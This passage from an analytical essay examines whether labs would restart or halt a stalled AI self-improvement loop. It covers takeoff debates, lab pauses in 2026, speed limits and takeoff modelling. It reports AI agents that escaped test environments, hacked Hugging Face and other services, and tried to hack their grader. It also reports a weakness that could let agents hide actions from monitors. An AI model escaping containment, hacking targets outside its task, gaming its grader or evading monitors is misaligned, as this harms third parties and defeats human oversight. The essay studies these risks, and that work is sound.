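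Hall thinks these arguments generalise from minds and programs below some critical level. His main counterexample is the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, grow old and get set in their ways, but he sees no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn, because a different scientist can overturn ideas that others won't give up. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

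He suspects that the average person is just below the critical level and that research scientists, whose IQ he puts at about 140, are above it. He suggests that a greatly sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off. He thinks people would first have to raise human-level AIs to the level of research scientists and create a community of them.

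If Hall is right, people should expect early systems to stall and would know roughly what to add. Laboratories already try to make each model more capable. They can also run thousands of copies of a model, but copies that think alike make a poor scientific community. Models from different companies, or human researchers with unusual views, would add variety.

The IQ threshold is the weakest part of Hall's case because he accepts that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but coding is the part of AI research that models have most clearly taken over. His example of the scientific community is more convincing, but it shows only that people can keep learning together. It is still unclear whether a group of AIs with shared weaknesses could do the same.

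Some researchers in the interview study were more specific about what might be missing. One, at a leading AI company, described a "bootstrapping level" that requires a model that can evaluate and rank its own answers. The researcher expected that human time would no longer limit progress once a model reached that level. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

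People have a good record of supplying missing ideas in AI. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) gives several examples of progress that needed both new data and new methods. One was the image collection ImageNet and the neural network AlexNet. Later, researchers trained much larger models on text from the web, and then combined examples of people's instructions with training on human feedback. Each advance took many smaller results and dead ends, so people might well find the next idea, but it could take them years.

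Chips and data are easier to supply because they are for sale. If progress takes a community, a self-improving AI also has good reason to trade with the human economy instead of working alone. Suppose it would need 1,000 days to design and make a better chip itself, but could earn the price of one in 50 days by writing software. Trading would save it 950 days, and other people would keep improving the chips on the market. An AI working alone would have to keep up with all its potential suppliers.

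A researcher in the interview study similarly argued that AI companies have strong incentives to trade with the rest of the world because they know much less about every other field. Trade can't provide an idea that nobody has had, but companies could use the proceeds to pay people to look for it.

However, the supply of skilled people might shrink. A professor in the study expected companies to need far fewer researchers once AI could improve itself. If a laboratory laid off most of its researchers while self-improvement was going well, it might have nobody left who understood the system when it stalled.

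### Would they want to?

The interview study is the best evidence here on what motivates the people involved, but its evidence on restarts is indirect because none of the questions was about what to do with a stalled system. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were in academia, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

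Their answers suggest that laboratories would be under strong pressure to keep going. The professor who expected companies to need fewer researchers also said that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". A company that would remove people to speed up its research would probably bring them back for the same reason. The startup founder stressed that laboratories want to beat one another and have to show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. A former employee of a leading company worried that the first to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead.

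A laboratory might therefore try to restart a system even if the odds were poor. If an attempt had a 10% chance of producing $50 billion in value, it would be worth spending up to $5 billion on it. Rivalry makes it more likely that somebody will try. If five laboratories had stalled systems and each independently had a 30% chance of trying to restart its own, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would try. The others would then have more reason to follow.

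But those decisions would not really be independent. Laboratories use similar methods and compete for money from the same investors, so a stall at one could make investors doubt them all. A company that had raised money on the promise of rapid self-improvement might lose its funding just when it needed to pay for a restart.

The history of AI gives some support to this worry. Haase observed that people usually abandon AI projects after a brief period of attention, and that Lenat's efforts to explain and fix AM's problems were unusual. Haase's own paper discusses Cyrano, a reimplementation of EURISKO at MIT, but most of the field turned to other work. However, people had little to gain from restarting EURISKO, whose tournament win had made Lenat an honorary admiral in the Traveller navy. Many more people would have a stake in a system that earned billions of dollars a year.

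A company could also decide that a stalled system was good enough. If the system's work sold well, the company could cut research spending and keep the profit. This would be attractive if the company had no competitors, but otherwise it would risk losing customers to the first rival that restarted its own system. Competition is therefore probably a stronger reason than profit alone to help a stalled system restart.

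Fear doesn't seem to have stopped people so far. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet companies employing some of them are working towards it. Fear might have more effect after a stall, because people could then leave the system stalled by doing nothing.

In many cases, though, people would help restart a stalled system just by continuing their existing work. Researchers would have been improving the system before it stalled, and they would still have their jobs, budgets and unfinished projects afterwards. A laboratory would have to deliberately decide to restart the system only if it had already handed over all the work of improving it to AI.

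The study recruited some participants through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, so its sample was not random, and people with strong views may have been more willing to talk. The interviews also preceded most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic. But the pressures the researchers described don't depend much on exact opinions. At least one leading laboratory would very probably try to restart a stalled system if the help seemed affordable and likely to be temporary. Its commitment would be less certain if returns had run out, because it would then have to pay for every further gain.

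### Help that nobody intends

People could restart a stalled system without noticing that it had stalled. For example, if the AI stalled because it had too few chips, it would start improving again once the company bought more with the money customers paid for its work.

The researchers pointed out in ten of the interviews that serving customers also uses up chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers, and earns enough to increase its stock by 50% a year. That leaves 40 units for research at first, 60 after a year, 90 after two years and 135 after three. If it had used everything for research and earned nothing, it would still have 100. In this example, serving customers slows the system's research for more than two years and then speeds it up.

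Extra chips would also allow more attempts at finding a missing idea, but they would help an AI much less if it couldn't tell good research from bad.

People could also supply judgement and ideas without knowing it. If a laboratory trains its models on conversations with users, everyone who corrects a mistake contributes a little judgement. A scientist working on something else might publish the missing idea, and the AI might read it. Routine maintenance can also help. EURISKO once found that adding a quick test to a Lisp function made it faster. The speedup was due to a small bug in the Lisp system, and fixing that bug would have sped up any program that used the function, including EURISKO.

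Help of this kind is poorly targeted, because people who don't know about a stall can't direct their efforts at its cause. But it is also hard to withhold. Even if every researcher at a laboratory refused to work on the stalled system, the laboratory's customers would still be paying for its chips.

### Help by design

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, propose keeping people in AI research. They argue that laboratories should try to build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that can do without them. Laboratories would develop tests and training data for collaboration, as they have done for coding, and use them for every stage of research, from choosing problems to analysing errors. The aim is for people and AI to increase each other's knowledge and ability.

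Under this plan, people would always help the AI, so nobody would have to decide whether to restart it. If the AI's contribution stopped growing, its human colleagues would already be working on the problem. They would also have kept their research skills and might understand the system better than people who had left it to run alone. If the AI taught them enough, they might be able to diagnose faults that researchers today could not. However, the laboratory would rarely see the AI work alone, so it would find it harder to know how far the AI could go by itself.

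Weston and Foerster expect joint research by people and AI to be both faster and safer than self-improvement without people, though they support this with arguments rather than an experiment. The claim about speed is plausible for now, because agents did badly when researchers left them alone with open-ended questions. It may not remain true, since Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas.

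Suppose a project would take people 100 days. If AI did 90% of the work 100 times as fast and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 10.9 days. If AI could do all the work equally well, it would take one day. A laboratory that kept people involved would then give up most of the available speed, and its rivals might not do the same.

The proposal also leaves open how long people would be needed. Weston and Foerster want people to remain necessary to research and decisions, but they expect success to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Once such a system existed, people would take part because a laboratory chose to include them, and competition would give the laboratory a reason to stop including them. If the system later stalled, a laboratory that had let its researchers go would have to rebuild a team before it could help.

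## Whether people would halt it instead

A laboratory could also halt self-improvement, by its own choice or because a government orders it. If the loop has already stalled, people seem to need only to leave it alone, whereas halting a running loop means interrupting a process that is working, perhaps in a hurry.

### Why not restarting looks easier

People who want to stop a running system may have very little time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm that notifies the company's safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People could take months to decide what to do with a stalled system, because it wouldn't get better at improving itself in the meantime.

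Leaving a system stalled also costs a company less at first, because it can keep selling the system's work and gives up only future improvements. Interrupting research that is going well is more expensive. OpenAI reports that securing its research environments after an incident in July brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These advantages shrink if people are still improving the system when it stalls, as they would be at OpenAI and Anthropic today. Their ordinary work might restart the self-improvement loop, so keeping it stalled would take almost as deliberate a decision as stopping it while it was running.

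### Everyone has to hold back

Stopping a running loop can be worthwhile even if no other laboratory does the same, because it addresses a danger inside one company. The main reason not to restart a stalled system is to prevent a takeoff, and that works only if everyone able to start a takeoff holds back.

A halt is less likely to hold the longer it has to last. Suppose five laboratories could restart their systems, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that none of them restarts is 59% over one year and 7% over five years. For the halt to have an even chance of lasting ten years, each laboratory's yearly chance of restarting would have to be about 1.4%.

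More organisations would also become able to attempt a restart as researchers changed jobs and published their methods, and as chips improved. If the cost of a restart halved every two years, an attempt that cost $5 billion at first would cost about $160 million ten years later. If 20 organisations were able to try, each with the same 10% chance of restarting in a given year, the halt would have only a 12% chance of lasting the year.

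As with attempts at a restart, these decisions wouldn't be independent, and a law could make every laboratory hold back. The figures are therefore a reason to doubt a halt that depends on laboratories deciding separately, and anyone who wants a long halt has reason to seek an agreement.

How hard a stall is to preserve also depends on what the system lacks. If it lacks one idea, a single researcher could supply it in a paragraph, and nobody could take it back. If it lacks chips, governments have more control, because they can count and restrict physical goods. If returns have run out, anyone who breaks the halt needs a research staff for years, which others might notice. The stall caused by a missing idea is therefore the hardest to preserve, and it is also the most tempting to end, because a little help would bring a lot of growth.

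Some existing proposals would slow the spread of methods and hardware. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants better protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. These measures would slow Chinese laboratories but not American ones.

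### The pauses of 2026

Nobody has yet had to decide what to do about a stalled modern system, but OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted parts of their research in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to new, more secure environments first. On 18 August, a significant share of the work with Astra, a model it had not yet released, was still on hold.

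By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, which was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued. OpenAI used the two weeks to test and strengthen its research environments and to monitor more of its models' activity. The largest run stayed on hold after the pause ended and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

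In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, then had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. On 1 October, after 11 days, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

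This was the closest anyone came in 2026 to halting a research loop. For those 11 days, OpenAI neither trained its most capable models nor used them for their usual internal work. But 11 days is only 3% of a year, and the pause didn't apply to less capable models.

OpenAI also took 22 days to tell the public that the pause was over, announcing the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have needed a better source than that announcement to know when the pause had ended.

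Anthropic also had incidents, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the delay is six weeks, until January 2027, and that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei presented the delay as a way to meet safety and security goals rather than a response to any one incident.

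Anthropic's postponement and OpenAI's hold on its largest run both delayed training that hadn't begun, so they resemble a decision not to restart a stalled system more than the other pauses do. OpenAI kept its hold in place longer than its two-week pause, and Anthropic's six-week postponement is the longest stop of known length. This is mild evidence that companies find it easier to delay a start than to interrupt work already under way. But both companies intended to go ahead once their security was better, which is different from leaving a system stalled indefinitely.

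Neither company stopped releasing models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *AI #197*, by thezvi, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up over much of the same period.

### Who wants to slow down, and who doesn't

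*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier" and says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. One of his reasons is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

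Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

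Other lab heads agreed, at least in general terms. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. But Musk's whole response was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman fully endorsed the plan.

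President Trump rejected a slowdown because he expects the United States would lose its lead. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times objected that Amodei's plan for a slowdown was an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both treat AI as a race, so neither country is likely to hold back for long without good evidence that the other is doing the same.

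Companies have the same problem with their rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. The argument against it is that the new policy removes the promise to pause in close races, where it matters most. OpenAI makes a related complaint. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

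Investors now have a say too. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

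thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. This is a good question to ask about a stall, because the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone's systems had stalled and everyone had agreed to leave them alone. Someone who still wanted to restart them would have to rely on the benefits of AI and the belief that it can be safe.

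Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because people might be unable to control an AI they couldn't understand, even if its goals were exactly right. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, says Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it gets.

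Others want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do this. Casar argues that slowing down isn't enough if the result is still too powerful for people to control.

Whether any of this becomes law is uncertain. Punto Informatico says the chances may be better in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump can still veto a bill.

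### Ways to halt self-improvement, and how to check them

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists restrictions that laws or companies could impose, including monitoring, human control, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement.

Anthropic has adopted one kind of speed limit, a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. He accepts that two weeks is short, but thinks it is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one and to give researchers time to study the new model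 first.

A waiting period sets a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. If nothing else took time and each round raised capability by 20%, a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year and growth of more than a hundredfold, while a 60-day wait would allow six rounds and roughly a threefold gain. Training currently takes much longer than 14 days, so Anthropic's rule will slow it only slightly for now, but the rule would matter more if training became very fast.

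An inspector checking a waiting period would need records of which model did which work. The inspector would also have to judge what the work was for, since better testing software might help both safety research and the training of the next model. The wait starts when training ends, so the rule would need to specify whether a company may use unfinished versions of the model during training.

Someone inside the company could check these things. According to Punto Informatico, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October. But Thezvi thinks the laboratories are giving evaluators less than they promised, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic kept some details out of METR's published findings to avoid helping its rivals, and an inspector would need the same kind of detail.

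A monthly limit on capability would also need a scale that works for every laboratory. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

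Pauses at set levels need the same kind of scale, and someone with the authority to enforce them. OpenAI wants laboratories to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor the models. Diario TI notes that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be, who would check it and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed outside testers block training or deployment.

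Laboratories would have to test a model before it reaches the limit. OpenAI was already working with Astra when it found evidence that the model might be at the Critical level. If a model can gain 20% between tests, a laboratory that must not pass 100 on some scale has to stop at about 83. A jump after a long stall could be larger than 20%, and the laboratory would have no recent trend to predict it from.

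A ban is easiest to check when the banned activity needs a lot of equipment. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the software around an existing model, so an inspector counting chips would probably miss an experiment like that. Governments could therefore more easily enforce a ban on AI training its own successors than a ban on agents editing their own code.

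Most of these rules would allow people to restart a stalled system. A waiting period would only slow what followed. A limit on capability would permit a restart if the system had stalled below the limit. To keep the system stalled, governments would need to set the limit near the level where it had stopped, or ban the restart itself. That ban would be very hard to enforce if the system had stalled for lack of an idea, because inspectors would have to watch what researchers think about and publish.

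### What people could do with the time

A common objection to any halt is that it only makes the restart faster. Chips and ideas accumulate while the loop is stopped, and laboratories can use them all at once when it resumes.

The usual reply is that safety research and institutions can also advance during the halt. Amodei accepts that this was a poor argument in 2023, when people who wanted a pause had no good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

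The pauses of 2026 give this reply some support. In 11 days, OpenAI's agents found several ways out of the company's research environments, and its staff fixed them. The work also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, though neither METR nor Redwood had verified this by late October.

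Those are gains in security, where a team can find a fault and fix it within days. Alignment is much harder, and nobody knows how long a halt would have to last to make a difference. Amodei's year or two is a guess, and it is far longer than any pause the companies have tried.

A stall would be a better time for this research than a pause in a loop that is still working. People would be studying the same system they might later restart, whereas findings about a fast-improving system can be out of date by the next version. The stalled system could also do some of the safety research itself, though this would help less if poor judgement had caused the stall, since safety research needs good judgement too.

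Building institutions takes longer than patching security flaws. A two-year stall might give Congress time to pass a law and evaluators time to learn how to inspect a laboratory, but commitments can weaken in that time, as Anthropic's pledge did. People are less likely to waste a halt if they agree at the start on what has to improve before it ends. OpenAI ended its September pause after making specific repairs, and Amodei's proposed law would require companies to meet safety thresholds before going further.

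Evidence from 2026 suggests that laboratories will stop briefly after an alarming incident and resume when they think they have fixed the cause. A stall might not alarm anyone, and competitors would each have a reason to restart self-improvement first. Laboratories could voluntarily hold off for weeks or months. A halt lasting years would probably require a law in the United States, an agreement with China, and a system that stalled for lack of something governments can withhold.

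## How a stall changes the expected course of a takeoff

A stall delays the takeoff even if people eventually restart the system, and growth then resumes in a world with more chips and stronger rivals. How much this matters depends partly on whether a takeoff would be smooth or jerky, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

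Progress in computing has been fairly steady while the people doing the research have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky thought this would change once computers did the research, because a bottleneck would also slow the work needed to remove it, and a breakthrough would speed up the search for the next one. He expected progress either to peter out or to take off. For it to stay steady instead, diminishing returns would have to remain at exactly the right strength through every change of hardware and method.

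The multiplier used earlier for Anthropic, 1/(1 − f), gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose harder problems lower the feedback strength f by 0.1. If f was 0.5 before, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.67, and the laboratory loses a sixth of its pace. If f was 0.9, the multiplier falls from 10 to 5, and the laboratory loses half its pace. A rise of 0.1 from 0.9 would bring f to 1, where the loop sustains itself.

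Yudkowsky expected stalls, or something close to them, and thought they could end suddenly. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make the improvements it had already planned. The AI might then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent many more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, the 50 years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, which could push the feedback past the threshold where it sustains itself, as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

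One reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if the path was too complicated to predict. He replied that people can judge that an asteroid is unlikely to hit a small target without knowing its exact path. But the timescales that matter to people run from a day to ten years, a factor of more than 3,000, so the target here isn't very small. Another objection, which has held up so far, was that people would do much of the work on the AI for years and supply its parts after that, so its progress would be tied to their pace.

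Hanson also expected AI to improve AI, but with many contributors and no single system getting far ahead of the rest. LessWrong's page *Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises his view as a mostly slow and gradual accumulation of improvements. On this view, one system's stall hardly slows overall progress. Suppose 100 equally productive groups each stall 10% of the time, independently of one another. On average, 90 are making progress at any given time, and the number almost never drops below 80. A stalled group can also learn from the others. If a single system did all the work and stalled just as often, all progress would stop 10% of the time.

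The averaging fails if all the groups get stuck on the same problem. Laboratories train similar models on similar data, so a hundred laboratories could be waiting for the same missing idea.

Both sides can claim some of the evidence since 2008. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, count AlphaZero in Yudkowsky's favour because it went far beyond human play without needing recursive self-improvement. But research lacks the perfect test of success that a board game has. Hanson's picture fits the spread of computing power at the end of 2025, when the five best-resourced AI developers probably had less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It also fits the linear rise in the best models' scores since September 2024, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports as 14 points a year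 on its capabilities index.

A straight line doesn't refute Yudkowsky, though, because his prediction concerns a loop with strong feedback, and METR's figures for Anthropic are consistent with a feedback strength of only about 0.4. Computing power may also become more concentrated. In a simple illustration by Epoch, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power keeps growing a third faster than the total. They would have about 80% within five years, and the rest of the world would then find it much harder to make up for a stall at either company.

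### A takeoff with stalls in it

Suppose a takeoff consists of ten doublings of capability, a rise of about a thousandfold, and each doubling takes a month. Each doubling has a 10% chance of a stall, and people always need six months to restart the system.

The chance of getting through all ten doublings without a stall is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Those runs finish in ten months. Another 39% stall once and take 16 months. The remaining 26% stall at least twice and take 22 months or more. The mean and the median are both 16 months. A forecaster who left out stalls would predict ten months, which would be too short about 65% of the time.

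Stalls matter most in a fast takeoff. In this example, where each doubling takes a month, they add 60% to the expected length. If each doubling took a year, the same stalls would add only 5% to a ten-year takeoff.

Now suppose that people never restart after one stall in five, because they can't or decide not to. Each doubling then has a 2% chance of being the last, and about 82% of runs finish. Those that finish take 14.9 months on average instead of 16, because runs with more stalls are less likely to finish. Anyone who studied only completed takeoffs would therefore underestimate how common stalls are.

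The 10% chance of a stall and the six-month restart are invented, and no data exist to replace them. The example is more useful for comparing the effects of these assumptions than for predicting how long a takeoff would take. Doubling the chance of a stall to 20% raises the mean to 22 months and cuts the share of uninterrupted runs to 11%. Lengthening each restart from six months to two years raises the mean to 34 months but leaves that share at 35%.

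### When stalls share a cause

The calculation treats stalls as independent. But a system with poor research judgement at the second doubling probably still has it at the sixth. Stalls could share a cause in several ways, which lead to very different results. The table still uses month-long doublings and six-month restarts.

| How stalls arise | Done in 10 months | Mean length | 22 months or more | Done if one stall in five is permanent |
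|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% at each doubling | 35% | 16 months | 26% | 82% |
| Half of systems have a 2% chance at each doubling, half have 18% | 48% | 16 months | 29% | 83% |
| One shared cause, which the first restart removes | 35% | 13.9 months | 0% | 87% |
| One system in ten stalls at every doubling, the rest never | 90% | 16 months | 10% | 91% |

In the last case the mean is still 16 months, but no run takes close to that. Nine in ten finish in ten months, and the others take almost six years. The mean would be a bad guide to policy here, because people would face either a takeoff with no pauses or one with plenty of time to react.

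In the third case, the first repair fixes the underlying weakness, so people can't count on another stall to give them time to prepare. This is the most hopeful case for anyone who wants a takeoff, and the most worrying for anyone relying on repeated stalls to slow it down. EURISKO's history suggests that one lasting repair won't always be enough to prevent further stalls. Lenat's new way of writing rules was such a repair, but he still had to restart the program by hand in every new subject.

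### What builds up during a stall

Computing power keeps growing while a system is stalled. AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to a headline of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, capacity after a six-month stall would be √2.6, or about 1.61, times what it was at the start, and the extra 61% is the overhang. The capacity to run agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year, which would more than double it in six months.

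These figures cover the whole world, and one laboratory can grow its capacity faster by taking a larger share. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, or doubled about every six months. But global growth may be slowing. Epoch AI finds some signs of this in sales of new chips, though they aren't statistically significant. If capacity only doubled each year, the overhang after six months would be 41%.

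An overhang speeds up progress after the restart, but by less than its size suggests, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Suppose the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, and five of the ten doublings are left. With 61% more chips, they take 3.9 months instead of five, which recovers about one of the six months lost to the stall. Returns are much lower in Yudkowsky's example, where 10,000 times the hardware brought ten times the speed, and the same overhang would recover only about half a month. A pause would therefore make later growth explosive, as is popularly feared, only if it were very long or if some other change in the system let it use the chips much better.

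Whether the extra chips would help end the stall depends on what caused it. If the next improvement shows up only in an experiment that needs three times the existing stock of chips, growth of 2.6 times a year would make the stock big enough in about 14 months, even if no one were trying to end the stall. An experiment that needs ten times the stock would become possible in about two years and five months. If the AI is searching for an idea that it has some chance of finding, 61% more attempts a day would cut an expected three-year wait to less than two years, provided the extra attempts really are different from the others. More chips would do little to end a stall caused by bad judgement or missing data.

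A short stall probably wouldn't interrupt the growth in chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity due to open in the next six months is already under construction. A stall of two or three years could interrupt it, because investors who expected a takeoff might not keep funding the spending once progress levelled off. Companies were on course to spend on AI chips and data centres at a rate of almost $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI warns that further rapid growth isn't guaranteed. If spending merely stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, because the new chips would add to the old ones.

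Knowledge builds up too if people keep working. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, which would give another factor of nearly 1.6 over six months. Together, the two gains would make the laboratory's chips about two and a half times as productive. But a laboratory can't use all of that at once, because many improvements help only after it has trained a new model with them, which can take three months or more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this delay to its model in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

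### Where on the path the stall happens

In the ten-doubling example, suppose the AI matches the best human researchers after the fifth doubling. A six-month stall makes the takeoff last 16 months whether it comes after the second doubling or after the eighth. With the early stall, the AI reaches human level in month 11 and the takeoff ends five months later. With the late stall, it reaches human level in month five and the takeoff ends 11 months later. People who wanted to pass a law before AI could outdo its own researchers would have more than twice as long with the early stall.

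An early stall also gives people a useful warning. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord worries that large jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful AI. A stall below human level restores some of that chance, while researchers can still check the AI's work. However, the worst problems may not have appeared by then. They would appear in a system well above human level, but people might not recognise them and would have to trust the system's account of its own research.

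A stall at any level helps a developer's rivals, unless they get stuck at the same point. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At a rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI led by about seven weeks. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. If OpenAI alone had stalled for six months at that point, Anthropic would have overtaken it, and an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released, would have come close to matching it at hacking.

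During a fast takeoff, the same delay means a much bigger difference in capability. If both double their capability every month, a rival three months behind has an eighth of the leader's. If the leader stalls, the rival closes that gap in three months. Ord expects a fast takeoff to make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, and a late stall would counteract that, but it would also put systems well above human level in more hands. Whether that is better than one winner taking all depends on who is in the lead and how careful the others are.

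A system that stalls at a low level may still be dangerous. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger point out that an AI could be dangerous before it can improve itself. If its mind is complicated and messy, it might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone while it still doesn't understand its own workings. They say the big update of the preceding decade was that people might fumble their way to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it does much self-improvement. Salib agrees that self-improvement isn't necessary for catastrophe.

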